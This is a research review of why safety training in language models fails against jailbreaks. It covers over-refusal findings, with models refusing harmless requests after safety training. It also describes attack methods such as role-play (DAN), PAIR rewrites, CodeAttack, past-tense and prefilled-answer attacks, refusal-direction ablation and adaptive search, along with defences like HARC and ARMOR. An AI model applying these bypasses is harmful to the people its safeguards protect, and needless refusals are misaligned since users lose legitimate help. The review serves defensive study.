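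Seven categories are too few to estimate either rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 96% for five out of seven, and from under 1% to 58% for one out of seven. If the two attacks were equally effective, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Shida and colleagues report a result for only one of the three techniques by itself, so the 14.3% does not describe single techniques in general. They also report no result for plain requests. One pair did as well as all three together, which suggests that the choice of techniques mattered more than their number.

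Shida and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra tasks, which they say leave the model too little capacity to judge safety. They did not test this explanation with an equally demanding prompt that lacked the jailbreak techniques. They also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning changes how likely existing abilities are to appear but does not create new ones. If so, the ability to write harmful answers may well survive safety training, but this does not show how widely a tendency to refuse will generalise.

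The experiment also cannot show that RLHF caused the failure. Shida and colleagues note that gpt-oss-20b also learned to reason about safety before answering and to prioritise system instructions over user instructions. They had no version trained without reinforcement learning for comparison, and no evidence of which combinations of disguises the training included. The test shows that some combined disguises worked on this model, but it is weak evidence for how large the effect is or what causes it.

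### Does reward training generalise better than imitation?

Many researchers believe that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces this belief to experiments on synthetic tasks, and points out that later comparisons used very different conditions. Few studies have tested it on safety.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) applied several methods to the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. These include PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF; KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad; and ORPO, which adds a preference loss to SFT. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing. The requests in the first column come from the dataset used for safety training, and those in the other two come from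 unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Familiar dataset | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |

The SFT model was trained without safety data, so its results don't measure how well SFT teaches refusal. The other four models were trained with safety data, and of these the DPO and PPO models generalised best to unfamiliar requests. DPO did about as well as PPO even though it doesn't use reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning cannot fully explain their advantage. The unfamiliar requests came from other safety datasets, so the comparison did not test jailbreaks.

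Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning using the same safety prompts. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, SFT raised the safety score on one benchmark from 0.37 to 0.76, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.78. On another benchmark, SFT raised the score from 0.26 to 0.59, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.66. Jia and colleagues say they did not include targeted adversarial attacks, so reinforcement learning's small gains over SFT may not extend to disguised requests.

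Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They trained separate versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and similar amounts of compute. They attacked each version with GCG, PAIR, the persuasion attack PAP and AutoDAN, the predecessor of AutoDAN-Turbo. Some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, so the models had already seen disguised requests, but not these attacks.

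Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Even without written reasoning, it did better on average than SFT with reasoning. Under GCG, however, SFT with reasoning did better, perhaps because the model could still answer safely after the attack disrupted its reasoning. When both models reasoned, reinforcement learning did better under both GCG and PAIR. Among replies whose reasoning kept its proper format, the reinforcement learning model resisted PAIR 94% of the time and the SFT model 73%. Kim and colleagues also found that raising the share of harmful prompts in training made little difference to the safety of the SFT and DPO models.

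This is fair evidence that reward training can generalise better, at least in one small model. But the SFT model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model whose answers were not always safe, while reinforcement learning used a direct safety score, so the two methods also taught different behaviour. Later training stages do not always add refusals, since Olmo 3 lost a few after SFT.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*" (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning and found that the source of the SFT examples mattered a great deal. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. SFT with one correct answer per problem generalised worse than reinforcement learning, which had eight attempts per problem. When SFT had as many answers as reinforcement learning had attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones,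 it generalised about equally well. It did better still when 90% of the answers came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from another model, so SFT was partly copying what reinforcement learning had already found.

Kim and colleagues matched the number of answers in this way, but their answers came from a larger outside model. Hou and colleagues found that training on answers from such a source generalises less well. A fairer test on jailbreaks would also train the SFT model on safe answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

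## Does the model miss the harm, or recognise it and answer anyway?

A model that answers a disguised request may have missed the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Attack success rates don't distinguish between these cases. Training has to teach a model that misses the harm to recognise it in unfamiliar wording, but teach a model that already detects the harm to refuse. In Wang and colleagues' plots, disguised harmful requests lay among harmless ones, but this does not establish which explanation is correct. Other researchers have looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal inside models.

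### How a direction represents a property

At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A property such as harmfulness has a direction in that space if moving the point that way makes the model behave as if the text were more harmful.

The usual way to find a direction is to run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average each group's activations at one layer and one token, and subtract. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the two averages, the direction is

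*v* = (*h*₊ − *h*₋) / ‖*h*₊ − *h*₋‖

The product *h* · *v* then measures how strongly a new prompt's activations *h* point in the direction *v*. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *v* would be (1, 0), and a new prompt at (4, 3) would score 4.

A high score might accompany refusal without causing it, so researchers also add the direction to the activations of harmless prompts, or remove it from those of harmful ones. To remove it, they replace *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, which turns (4, 3) into (0, 3). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports both experiments. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests gave unsafe answers after the direction was removed, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

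These experiments show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in more than harmfulness, since models refuse them and they are often blunter. The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* argues that the direction tracks register, the style of the wording.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, all stated plainly. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. They chose these two positions because models refused harmful requests much less often without the closing markers.

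When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they were close to those for harmless requests that the model had also accepted. The activations thus seemed to reflect harm at the first point and whether the model would accept the request at the second. On Llama 2, the directions extracted at the two points were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (a right angle is 0).

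According to the forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the model might simply have misjudged the accepted requests by the end of the prompt. The team therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

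The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because a direction that only promoted refusal would not be expected to produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because making refusal words more likely would produce "No" regardless of how the model judged the request.

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low for jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds. A detector they built from the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. Most of these prompts therefore still triggered the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, even though it answered them.

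### Which jailbreaks weaken which signal

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to the model's answer, using the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closest around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen, they were far apart through most of the network. In layers where the directions are far apart, a prompt can activate one without the other.

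The team measured both signals on successful prompts from PAIR and two other attacks: DAN, which asks the model to play a character without restrictions, and CodeAttack, which recasts the request as a programming task. On Llama, DAN weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. PAIR left the refusal signal strong but pushed the harmfulness signal below its level for harmless prompts, perhaps because PAIR's rewrites resemble educational questions. CodeAttack weakened both signals, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

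The PAIR prompts succeeded despite a strong refusal signal, which counts against the idea that such a signal produces a refusal. This result also conflicts with *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), which found that all six jailbreaks it tested, including PAIR, weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. That paper averaged over layers, whereas the main HARC comparison uses layer 27, which might explain some of the difference. The Qwen results do not help much to settle this, because HARC describes PAIR prompts on that model as moderate to high on both signals in one place and as negative on harmfulness in another.

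Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They found a second harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and a second refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies. Both signals were strong in replies to successful DAN and PAIR attacks. CodeAttack replies showed a moderate harmfulness signal, although the prompts had shown almost none. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to stop.

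Saying the model "recognises" the harm may be too strong. A model can't write about weapons without representing weapons, so its activations will differ from those for harmless text whether or not it treats the difference as a sign of harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) illustrates the gap between a detectable difference and recognition in a small Qwen model that complied after an attacker had supplied the start of its answer. A detector could identify the harm perfectly from the model's activations, but strengthening that signal also made the model refuse many harmless requests.

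### What coupling the signals achieved

HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, the training method that Chua and colleagues built on these findings. If *p*_harm and *p*_ref are the cosine similarities between a harmful prompt's activations and the two directions, the method adds this penalty:

max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the margin *m*. For harmless prompts, a similar penalty keeps both signals from rising above zero. The method applies the same penalties during the answer. It also trains the model to write refusals and penalises changes to its answers to harmless prompts. Nothing in the formula makes one signal depend on the other, but after training the two directions were much more alike in the layers the method targeted.

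The table gives the ASR in per cent for four attacks, and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. PAP is the persuasion attack, and DeepInception uses nested fiction. The SFT models learned from the same prompts and refusals as HARC.

| Model and training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Mean ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 10.9 |
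| Llama, SFT | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama, RR | 11.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 27.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, original | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, SFT | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen, RR | 51.5 | 48.3 | 64.7 | 39.2 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

HARC cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) by more than three-quarters on both Llama and Qwen while reducing over-refusal on XSTest. On CoCoNot, another test, over-refusal rose slightly on Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell on Qwen. Adding DPO lowered Llama's mean ASR to 1.5% but doubled Qwen's to 26.0%.

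These results are good, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation behind the method. On Llama, nearly two-thirds of HARC's advantage over SFT came from CodeAttack. Yet CodeAttack prompts still looked harmless in the model's internal representations after HARC training, so a stronger link between the two signals is unlikely to explain that gain. The comparison with SFT also doesn't isolate the effect of this link, because only HARC penalised changes to harmless answers. That penalty could account for much of the difference in over-refusal.

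Chua and colleagues argue that a defence must act both before and during the answer, because some prompts hide the harm. In their own tests, though, versions that acted at only one stage resisted attacks about as well on average, and acting at both mainly reduced over-refusal. They did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it, and someone with access to the weights could undo it by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

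CodeAttack also shows a limit of HARC that Chua and colleagues acknowledge. HARC strengthens an existing harmfulness signal, so it can do little when a disguise removes that signal. SFT on plain requests did even worse, making CodeAttack more successful on both models.

### A mismatch built on purpose

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined tasks with material to perform them on, and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe. In English, for example, "design a bomb" would be unsafe, while "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" would be safe. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a single meaningless token, which stood for a refusal.

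To create mismatched generalisation, the team left some task words out of the safety data. Each omitted word had exactly the same function as one that was included, so swapping in the omitted word disguised a request without changing its intent. A model that had learned to refuse based on a word's function would have refused both versions.

Jain and colleagues then measured whether an input's activations *a* lay closer to the average for safe inputs, *μ*_safe, or for unsafe ones, *μ*_unsafe:

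‖*a* − *μ*_unsafe‖ − ‖*a* − *μ*_safe‖

A positive value means the input looks safe. Safety training pushed safe and unsafe inputs apart, and the team found the same separation in Llama chat models. In the artificial models, successful jailbreaks lay closer to the safe inputs, especially those from more effective attacks. Safety training's changes to the weights strongly affected plain unsafe inputs but barely affected successful jailbreaks.

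This is the clearest demonstration that refusal can fail because a request is unfamiliar, since the experimenters controlled what the models had seen. It can't show whether a real chat model also misses the harm, because the artificial models learned which inputs were unsafe only through refusal training. They had no separate representation of harm that could remain when refusal failed. Real models learn about harm from ordinary text. In an exploratory forum report, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, directions for harmfulness taken from late in pretraining, before any safety training, could steer the finished chat model, though only modestly.

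### Refusal in the first few words

A model might detect harm throughout its answer and still have learned to act on it only at the start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. A model writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x* one token at a time, so the answer's probability is a product:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

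In a shallowly aligned model, safety training has mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers and found that the probabilities differed far more in the opening tokens than in later ones.

A base model can look safe if its answers are made to begin with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when its answers were made to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with a slightly longer apology. Ordinary text rarely follows a refusal with compliance, so the base model already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun.

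Nothing in the usual training discourages this shortcut. People who write SFT examples do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so the reward seldom penalises continuing one. An attacker can exploit this by supplying the opening words of the answer.

The library assistant starts its essay without hesitation because nothing in the request resembles its training questions. This is mismatched generalisation, which concerns the prompts that safety training covered. Shallow alignment concerns the parts of the answer that the training changed, and is a separate problem from failing to see the intent. It does not explain why the assistant starts the essay so readily, but it may explain why the assistant continues when it reaches the murderer's name.

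Qi and colleagues say that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability. They trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks that target an answer's opening words. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment was necessary but not sufficient. A model trained this way could still answer a disguised request if it detected no harm in either the request or its own answer.

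### When harmless cues trigger refusal

Training can also tie refusal to something other than harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* studies the harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as a polite opening or an everyday object. A model may learn to refuse because of these cues, which is the kind of shortcut Wang and colleagues proposed.

The team had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though harmless data had four-fifths of the weight in training. The refusal rate fell to 45.4% as GPT-4o rewrote the requests to be less like the originals. The harmless requests that another model refused had activations closer to those of the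 triggers than the requests it answered did.

The same shortcut could make a model refuse harmless requests that contain the cue and miss disguised harmful requests that lack it. The library assistant might decline to say how many pages the last chapter has, because the question resembles its training examples, but name the murderer when asked for an essay. However, the study measured over-refusal and used plain harmful requests, so applying its findings to disguised ones is an inference.

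Results from the proposed remedy give the inference some support. The team trained the model on 248 harmless requests made from the triggers instead of about 22,000 ordinary ones. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, but the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, so some of the earlier refusals of harmful requests may have depended on the harmless cues.

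### Which disguises hide the harm

The evidence suggests that the model misses the harm behind some disguises, and recognises it behind others but answers anyway. The table summarises what the studies found in each model before it began its answer. The last row comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), which compared several kinds of jailbreak on older open models.

| Disguise | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Reading it favours |
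|---|---|---|
| Role-play (DAN) | Strong on Llama | The model detects harm and answers |
| Persuasion | Usually detectable on Qwen2 | The model mostly detects harm and answers |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Below the level of harmless prompts on Llama | The model misses the harm at first |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Close to the level of harmless prompts | The model misses the harm at first |
| Poems and distracting extra tasks | Weakened more than by other jailbreaks tested | The model partly misses the harm |

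Role-play and persuasion can leave the content of a request easy to read, which fits competing objectives as an explanation. Code changes the form of the request, which fits mismatched generalisation better. These categories overlap, because PAIR's rewrites often include an invented role or scenario too. None of these studies measured the harmfulness signal for requests in the past tense.

A jailbreak can weaken a model's harmfulness signal and still fail, so something else must also affect whether the model complies. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, successful jailbreaks weakened the signal in most models, but the poems and distracting tasks that weakened it most did not have the highest success rates.

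Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a single internal pattern could explain why jailbreaks succeed. They collected 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on the kinds of attack in their training data, and over 80% accurate on three of the five models. Their average accuracy on other kinds was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Changes to the activations also affected compliance more reliably when they followed non-linear patterns instead of a single direction. They conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features.

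Each reading therefore fits some disguises better than others, and neither explains them all. The evidence for both also comes from fairly small open models. A more direct test would be to have a model write down what a request is really asking for, which some reasoning models learn to do.

### Did safety training teach the wrong goal?

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that these failures are evidence of inner misalignment, where a model has learned a different aim from the one its developers intended, but both aims produce the same behaviour in training. Some researchers are optimistic that capable models will avoid this because human values are so common in the text they learn from.

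The post uses jailbreaks to test that optimism. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple and appears throughout the training text, and developers with strong reasons to succeed have spent years reinforcing it. No one rewards a model for explaining how to make a nerve agent. Models seem to know that such requests are harmful even while answering them. The post argues that if they still comply when the request is in another language or the past tense, they have learned something narrower than the intended rule.

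One commenter objected that a language model can play many characters, and that a prompt like DAN replaces the well-behaved assistant with a different character. The assistant's values could then be sound even though it wasn't the one answering. Andreoletti replied that the safety of the whole model is what matters, and that training has failed to keep the model playing the assistant.

The same commenter had a better reply for jailbreaks that use a story. A false account of an emergency or a bereavement works by describing circumstances in which answering might be right. An assistant that falls for the story is gullible, but its moral judgement may be sound. Such a story could hardly work on a model with no moral standards to appeal to.

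This reply is plausible for some prompts, but it doesn't apply to changes of tense or format, because they offer no justification. Even for persuasion, the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' detector found harm in most of the successful persuasion prompts, which suggests that the story had not convinced the model that the request was harmless. But a person can know that an act is harmful and still believe it is justified, and the detector cannot distinguish that from a simple failure to act on the harm.

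The post's argument is strongest where harm can still be detected inside the model, as with DAN. It is weaker for CodeAttack, where the model seems to miss the harm in the prompt, because a model with the right goal could make the same mistake. A model can also learn a narrow rule without having a wrong goal. If it has learned only to refuse blunt requests, or to begin its answers with an apology, it has failed to learn what its developers intended, but it may have acquired a habit rather than a goal.

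## Reasoning models under both attacks, and ARMOR's attempt to recover the intent

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, which can show how it interpreted a disguised request. Developers can also train the thinking itself. OpenAI did this for o1 and its successors, hoping that a model that reasons about its rules would recognise disguised requests that get past ordinary refusal training.

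### Why reasoning was expected to help

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces jailbreaks and over-refusal to two features of earlier safety training. A chat model has to answer immediately, without working through difficult cases. It also has to infer the rules from labelled examples, because developers use their written policy to produce the labels but never teach the model the text of the policy.

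Deliberative alignment teaches a model the safety policy directly. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then puts the relevant part of the policy in front of each training prompt, has a model reason about the request and answer it, and deletes the policy from the resulting examples. SFT on these examples teaches the new model to recall the policy and reason about it without being given the text. The final stage is reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policy. Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), described earlier, also deletes its guidelines before training.

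This should help with disguises because a policy describes what people may not ask for, whatever words they use. In an example OpenAI published, o1 receives a request in a simple cipher, with instructions that push it to comply. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, recognises that the user is trying to trick it, finds the rule that applies and concludes that it must refuse.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, without refusing harmless prompts more often. It also reports that o1 generalised well to out-of-distribution cases, but outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI has not released o1's training prompts. The StrongREJECT jailbreaks were written in advance, so they do not show how well o1 resists an attack that adapts to it.

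### More thinking helped most where the rules were clear

If reasoning protects these models, more reasoning should protect them better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this at OpenAI by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. The researchers did no adversarial training and gave the models no information about the attacks.

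Many of their tasks had one right answer. For example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a planted instruction to answer 42. On most of these tasks, the ASR fell towards zero as the models thought for longer. Longer thinking also helped against 35 ready-made jailbreaks. The team applied these to 60 harmful requests and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers to each request.

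Longer reasoning did not help against an adaptive attack that used harmful requests. An attacker model rewrote each request up to 25 times, using feedback on its earlier failures, and usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the requests and the judge. Many of the requests sought information that also has legitimate uses, and the attacker usually removed the harmful purpose early on. For example, it turned a request for help in concealing a dangerous plan into a general comparison of online privacy tools. Answering the rewritten request may break no rule, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and could still count the attack as a success.

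On this view, the rewriting had changed the underlying task in some of the successful prompts, rather than disguising it. That is convincing for the privacy example, but the team gives only examples and does not count how many successes the explanation covers. The attacker may also get what they wanted even if the task changed. Past-tense requests raised the same difficulty. An attack that filled the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded up to 25% of the time when the request was in the past tense, compared with less than 5% otherwise, and longer thinking again seemed not to help.

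Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was thinking. More thinking made their attacks harder but did not stop them. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest of five levels of thinking time and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, and nearly all of that drop occurred by the third level.

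Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More thinking time can make the judge more reliable in unfamiliar cases, but it cannot settle what an ambiguous law means, so they kept most of their experiments to unambiguous rules. Their main result is therefore least informative about requests where the policy is ambiguous, which disguised jailbreaks tend to use.

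Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar division in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time to ignoring them about 75% of the time. But the models' refusal rates on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

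Like Zaremba's team, Wu and colleagues suggest ambiguity as one reason. Their planted-instruction prompts also told the model explicitly what to ignore, while the harmful requests came with no such rule, so longer reasoning had less guidance to apply. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a more general explanation: extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data. In its experiments, reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already robust. If that holds for jailbreaks, longer reasoning cannot replace training on unfamiliar disguises.

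### Both attacks on reasoning models

*ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models against two stronger adaptive attacks: AutoDAN-Turbo, which automates the search for new disguises, and Adversarial Reasoning, which guides its search with a graded signal. The tests used 50 plain harmful requests from AdvBench, with a new search for each request on each model.

Besides OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, they tested two open methods. STAIR uses SFT and then DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to assess risk step by step. STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning that cites a written safety policy. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

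| Model | No attack | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary chat model | 2 | 96 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12 | 64 | 88 |
| o1 | 0 | 44 | 66 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| STAR-1 | 0 | 44 | 88 |
| STAIR after SFT | 0 | 36 | 78 |
| STAIR after DPO | 0 | 28 | 52 |

Every model trained to reason about safety refused all 50 plain requests. When the attacker could keep revising a disguise, at least a quarter of the same requests succeeded against each model, and usually far more. These models still did better than the ordinary Qwen model, which complied almost every time. No model in the comparison was trained on the same safety prompts paired with plain refusals, so the table does not show how much of that advantage came from reasoning.

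STAR-1's result may be worse than it looks. ARMOR lists the ordinary Qwen model as STAR-1's starting point, but Wu and colleagues describe the STAR-1 models as fine-tuned from DeepSeek's R1 series. If they are right, STAR-1 should be compared with the DeepSeek row, and safety training left the success rate of Adversarial Reasoning unchanged at 88%.

The two attacks were also judged differently. For AutoDAN-Turbo, GPT-4o scored each answer using the attack's own scoring instructions, and scores above 7 counted as successes. For Adversarial Reasoning, GPT-4o used HarmBench's instructions. The columns therefore do not show which attack is stronger. Adversarial Reasoning also normally needs the target's probabilities, and the paper does not explain what replaced them for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI's later o4-mini resisted AutoDAN-Turbo better in Liu and Xiao's tests.

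Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' reasoning and found that STAIR and STAR-1 often misidentified what a disguised prompt was asking for. Answers were much safer when a model had stated the intent correctly. The library assistant could fail in the same way, by misreading the request and then reasoning soundly from that mistake. It might write that the reader wants a literary essay about guilt, observe that the library allows literary essays, and go on to name the murderer.

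The link between identifying the intent correctly and answering safely may not be entirely causal, since a weak disguise makes the intent easier to identify and the request easier to refuse. But a model that misreads a harmful request as a harmless one has little reason to refuse it, and checking the misread version against a policy will not help.

### ARMOR's three steps

ARMOR is based on the idea that any successful jailbreak must still contain a core intent, or the answer would be useless to the attacker. If the model can state that intent plainly, it has turned an unfamiliar prompt into the kind of request that safety training covers well.

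An attacker hides a request by applying a disguise, so ARMOR tries to work backwards. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not see, contains a list of known disguises with definitions and a safety policy with 14 categories. The model then reasons in three steps before it answers:

1. It names the disguise on the list that best fits the prompt, or states that there is none.
2. It uses the definition of that disguise to state the core intent.
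3. It checks the core intent against the policy and judges whether the request is safe.

Suppose the library's list has an entry for questions presented as schoolwork. When the reader asks for an essay on how the last scene resolves the theme of guilt, the assistant first matches the prompt to that entry, then states the core intent as "tell me how it ends". The policy forbids revealing endings, so the assistant declines. If another reader asks for an essay on the first chapter, the assistant should find no disguise and write the essay.

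The reader who honestly wants an essay about the last scene still gets a refusal, as the library's rule requires. The greater danger is that the assistant reads a hidden motive into a request for an essay on the first chapter. Working backwards from a list of disguises makes this mistake more likely, because an entry can seem to fit an innocent prompt.

### Teaching the steps

To train the model on these steps, the team needed prompts for which it knew both the disguise and the intent. For some, a language model rewrote plain harmful requests, each with a disguise picked at random from the list. For others, OpenAI's o3-mini identified the disguise and the intent in existing jailbreak prompts, and the team kept the prompts whose intent was unsafe. For harmless prompts, the correct answer was "no strategy used" for the disguise and the prompt itself for the intent.

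The team then gave o3-mini each prompt with its correct answers and had it write the analysis as though it had worked out the answers itself. ARMOR's 50,000 training examples consist of 15,000 harmful prompts, 10,000 harmless ones from safety datasets and 25,000 ordinary requests for help.

If *x* is the prompt, *r* the list, *h* the policy, *d* the analysis of the disguise, *c* the analysis of the intent, *s* the safety check and *y* the answer, SFT raises the probability

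*p*(*d*, *c*, *s*, *y* | *x*, *r*, *h*) = *p*(*d* | *x*, *r*, *h*) × *p*(*c* | *d*, *x*, *r*, *h*) × *p*(*s* | *c*, *d*, *x*, *r*, *h*) × *p*(*y* | *s*, *c*, *d*, *x*, *r*, *h*)

Each factor depends on the steps before it, so an early mistake can carry through to the answer. During training, the team randomly removed irrelevant entries from the list to teach the model to consult whatever list it was given. An operator could then add a new disguise to the list without retraining the model.

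The model was then trained with stepwise DPO, which compares two versions of a single step. Ordinary DPO compares two complete answers, which reveals little about where the worse one went wrong. The model wrote four versions of each step, and GPT-4o scored them against the known disguise, intent or safety label. The model then continued from the best and the worst versions. If one version scored well and another much lower, the pair became a training example. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with the earlier steps added to the prompt. About 3,000 such pairs were enough for this stage.

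### Results and ablations

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against ARMOR on 4% of requests (two of 50), and Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on 8% (four of 50). Against STAIR after DPO, the best of the other models on average, the two attacks succeeded on 28% and 52%. A faster version, ARMOR-Think, shortens the safety reasoning to about a third of its length and starts free-form reasoning only after judging a request safe. The attacks succeeded against it on 4% and 6% of requests.

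ARMOR refused every prompt whose intent it identified correctly. It also refused many whose intent it misidentified, because the policy check caught some of the errors.

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Zhao and colleagues measured how often each version complied with disguised harmful prompts from two fixed sets. The table gives the percentages.

| Version | PAIR prompts | WildJailbreak |
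|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 78.4 |
| ARMOR | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| ARMOR without the list | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| ARMOR without the policy | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| ARMOR without either | 2.8 | 26.3 |
| Trained without the step that names the disguise | 13.1 | 5.2 |

Removing the list or the policy alone had a limited effect, but removing both raised compliance on WildJailbreak to 26.3%. Zhao and colleagues write that even without them ARMOR beat every other model, but o1 had the same rate on this test. Part of the rise may come from the change of format, since ARMOR was always given a list and a policy during training.

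The last row is the best evidence that working backwards from the disguise helps. A model that had never learned to name the disguise complied with 13.1% of the PAIR prompts, almost as many as the original Qwen model. The complete ARMOR complied with only 2.0%, even without the list. On these prompts, learning to look for a disguise mattered much more than having the list.

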